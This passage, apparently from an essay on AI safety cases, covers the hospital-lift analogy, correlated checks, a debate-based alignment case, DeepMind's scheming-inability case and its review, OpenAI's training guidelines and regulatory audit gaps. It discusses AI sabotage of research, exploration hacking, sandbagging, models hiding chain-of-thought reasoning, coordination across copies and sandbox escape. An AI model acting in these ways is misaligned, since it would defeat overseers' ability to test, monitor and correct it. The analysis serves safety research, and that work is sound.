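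As AI systems improve, no one may be able to explain some of their best research. The audit would stop that work even if it was correct and useful. A company that accepted the rule could therefore move only as fast as its staff could understand the research, while competitors might not accept the same limit. Bodkin and colleagues want the auditors to work inside the company but be independent of it, which would make it harder for managers to waive the rule when it slowed the company down.

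## Safety cases: combining evidence that is incomplete

A developer who wants to use a powerful system usually has several kinds of evidence about it, such as test results, proofs about some of its parts and the opinions of people who understand some of the work. None of these is enough alone. Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before a safety case can succeed.

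### What a safety case contains

Suppose a hospital wants to put a new lift into service. Its safety case would have four kinds of part:

- *Claims.* The main claim is that this lift is acceptably safe for carrying patients and staff in this building. Its authors break that into smaller claims, such as "the car never moves while a door is open" and "the brakes can stop a falling car".
- *Arguments.* These explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one. Here the authors would have to argue that a lift with good doors and brakes has no other serious way to hurt anyone.
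- *Evidence.* This includes the computer's check of all 61,440 states of the controller, the 3,000 trips without a failure and the maintenance records for the brakes.
- *Defeaters.* A defeater is a possibility that would undermine the case if it were true, such as a jammed door sensor. The authors should explain what they have done about each one, or why it doesn't matter.

An inspector's safety case is easier to challenge than a bare statement that she is 99% sure, because a colleague can point out risks it leaves out, such as fire.

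Safety cases come from industries where waiting for accidents to reveal faults would be too dangerous. British nuclear operators need them to keep their site licences, and the armed forces use them for aircraft. But a safety case can give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

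*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on AI safety cases for departing from the practice of established industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how it might hurt people and how to prevent that. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases after development, to justify releasing a model. By then a developer can reject the model or restrict its use, but it is too late to train it differently.

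### Three checks that miss the same failures

Combining checks strengthens a safety case only to the extent that the checks miss different failures, and the same is true of combining overseers. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous failures will together miss 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones.

Even a small overlap in what the checks miss greatly raises their combined miss rate. Suppose that none of the three checks can detect one failure in 100, and that each check independently misses about 9.1% of the others. Each check still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% that fully independent checks would miss. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 1.01%, because the shared blind spot stays at 1%. Developers also can't easily measure that blind spot, because they would need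 examples of failures that all their checks miss.

It helps to combine checks that would fail for different reasons. An honesty test and a reading of the chain of thought might both fail because the model is trying to look good, whereas a sandbox doesn't depend on the model's honesty. But greater capability could cause all three to fail, if the system can recognise the test, control what it writes in its chain of thought and find a flaw in the sandbox.

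OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm or raise an alarm. OpenAI concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a sensible way to test the sandboxes against OpenAI's current models, but it is weaker evidence about the next model, which may be better at breaking out.

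### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues tried to write down what a developer would need to show about a system slightly better than people at AI research. Most of the group worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

In one scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Developers trained the agent through debate, and every action it takes is still subject to debate and further training. A version of the model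 trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

The case has four main claims:

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | Its rewards have stopped rising, and a proof shows that good players can exist | A way to show that the agent has not held back winning strategies |
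| An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Theorems about debate, and trials with human judges | Evidence that the arguments are stable and that the judges share no serious biases |
| The error rate stays below a set limit in use | Developers keep retraining the agent on its real work | A substitute for retraining where even a few errors would be disastrous |
| The agent cannot do unacceptable harm at that error rate | Experts' analysis of how sabotage could happen | Assurance that errors cannot add up across separate runs |

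Buhl and colleagues see a major gap in the claim about training. An agent might avoid certain strong counterarguments to keep people from learning of them. Training reinforces only what the agent tries, so it would never reinforce the use of those arguments, and the agent's rewards could level off while it was still holding back. This is called exploration hacking. One idea for detecting it is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee against exploration hacking.

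The claim about errors needs an indirect argument, because people can't check the agent's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, impractical to run, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put every line of dispute to a judge. The developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process would find the truth. The process might fail to do so because a debater could use a word differently in different branches of the argument, and judges who saw only the end of each branch would not notice. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank, but this gap affects usefulness more than safety, because their preferred protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable.

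The claim about harm depends on how bad actions are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and effective sabotage would take 50 bad actions. An average run has ten. If the errors are independent, a run with 50 is practically impossible. But the average would also be 1% if the agent took 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might still coordinate without communicating, because they think alike.

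Buhl and colleagues judge that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Even if researchers filled every gap, it would apply only where a few mistakes cannot do much damage. Retraining the agent after a mistake is too late if one action could be catastrophic, which they expect to be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that a less capable system could first do useful alignment research under tight restrictions, and suggest debating several possible actions before the agent takes any of them.

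Even this sketch of a case for the system's honesty relies partly on claims about what AI systems can't do. Buhl and colleagues assume the system can't manipulate its own training, and they would use tests to argue that the model standing in for human judges is too weak to scheme.

### Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case that depended entirely on inability. It concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models, and it had two premises:

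1. To do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, a model used inside the company would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises hold, nobody needs to know what the model wants. This makes the argument much easier than a case for alignment.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and found its structure unusually clear. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make any decisions, how it defined "severe harm", or whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000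 employees.

DeepMind had supported the first premise by comparing the model with its staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not stealth.

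The CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, but the Knight Capital loss does not. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could point out that somebody planning such damage would have to conceal the plan. But concealing one bad update until it takes effect is much easier than deceiving colleagues for months.

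On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model lacked these abilities in real use. They declined to combine the results into one number, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments for why DeepMind's case might not justify using the model. In one, they criticised the tests because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and because the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether the tested system had the same tools and memory as the one people would use. In another, they criticised the comparison with employees, because copies of a model work faster than people, may all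 make the same mistake at once, and can produce more than anyone can review. In the last, they argued that testing a product is never enough by itself in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators also examine how the organisation works.

Barrett and colleagues did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. They set out to find reasons against using it, had little contact with DeepMind, and judged what may have been a research exercise by the standards for a deployment decision. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

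Barrett and colleagues consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest work to theirs, but METR had more contact with the developer. After its pilot report in 2025, Anthropic wrote another on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its review of that report in March 2026. Reviewers with such access can ask for missing evidence, whereas Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct much of it, including a description of the system and the ways it might cause harm.

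### Why an argument from inability expires

New AI models are better than old ones at many of the skills that scheming requires, and developers want some of these skills. A model that understands its own situation is a more useful assistant, so DeepMind was working to improve this ability even though its safety case relied on the model lacking it. Barrett and colleagues therefore think a safety case like this should specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

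The safety margin can disappear quickly. If tests put a model at a quarter of the dangerous level of some skill, and that skill doubles every six months, successors will reach the dangerous level within a year. If better tools or prompts would already double the model's score, the developer has six months. DeepMind's approach was to set an alert below the dangerous level and assume that, if a model didn't trigger it, models built before the next regular test would be safe too. That assumption fails if progress between two tests is larger than the margin.

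Test results also become harder to interpret as models get stronger. A weak model that fails a test of stealth is probably bad at stealth, but a much stronger model may be good enough at it to fail on purpose, so the same score is weaker evidence that the stronger model lacks the skill.

Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence of arguments, which Joshua Clymer and others set out in 2024, that can replace the inability argument as models improve. A developer can first argue for control, meaning that the safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. This argument also depends on the capability gap, since a strong enough model would get past the safeguards. After that, the developer has to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it would not try to do harm. The debate sketch was the first detailed attempt at such an argument, and most of its evidence is still missing.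 Developers may well face a period when they can no longer argue that their models are incapable or contained and can't yet show that the models are trustworthy, and a developer who took safety cases seriously would then have to stop.

### What OpenAI has asked of itself

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model, since a model can do damage while it is still in training. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into full safety cases, but doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models show unexpected complexity at each new level of ability.

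The guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Programs that score the model should not see its chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside or outside the company.

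*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a safety case would be reviewed. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

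The dissent and the automatic pause improve on a document that only its writers have read, because they let the process take account of defeaters both before and after approval. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. The proposal would give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to check the case, and the proposal's value will depend heavily on whether they can delay a run that the leadership wants. Following every guideline also wouldn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases.

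Altman and Brockman have since proposed that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggest perplexity as the measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Pachocki accepts this measure is hard to compare between laboratories. Such a rule needs a trigger that outsiders can check, but they can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them on its own private code.

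### What laws presuppose and what tests can show

Governments have begun to ask for evidence too. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that many of these assume that evidence is available on things such as hidden objectives or early signs of a loss of control, while outside evaluators can mostly observe only what a model does. As in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, good behaviour in tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective.

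The term "audit gap" refers to the difference between the access that a rule assumes and the access that outside evaluators have. California's SB-1047 would have required an outside judgement of safety and imposed civil penalties, but the governor vetoed it. The later SB-53 kept the concern with catastrophic risk but relied mainly on disclosure and incident reports. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to interpret the systems' output correctly, but it doesn't specify how to verify this. A picture highlighting the words that influenced an answer might satisfy the rule without explaining the answer.

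Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit reliance on behavioural tests, and want evaluators to have access to models' internals. They cite a study in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Investigators would also need to know that the probe works on kinds of deception absent from its training examples.

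Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internals are not mature enough to fill the gap. They present their claim that the gap is widening as a qualitative judgement, not a proven trend, and their ratings depend partly on what access they think an evaluator should be able to get. They also distinguish what a law requires from what anyone can verify. A company may comply by submitting documents or vouching for itself, so these laws do not strictly require proof, and the danger is that people will treat compliance as proof.

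They do think behavioural evidence is often adequate for moderate risks that break down into measurable parts, such as bias against some group or a narrow dangerous skill. Many decisions about AI concern risks like these. If regulators demanded proof that a model had no hidden objectives before anyone could use it, no developer could comply. Some people would welcome that, but regulators who did not intend a ban would have to accept weaker evidence for some uses.

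Partial evidence can justify a narrow claim when it can't justify a broad one. A developer who can't show that an agent is trustworthy may still be able to show that it can do little damage in 12 hours in an offline data centre, if people check the paper it writes before using it. These restrictions limit the number of actions that could cause a catastrophe, instead of requiring an extremely low risk for each one. They also limit what the developer gains from the agent, so the developer will want to extend the 12 hours to a month or connect the data centre to the internet. Each of these changes would need a new safety case.
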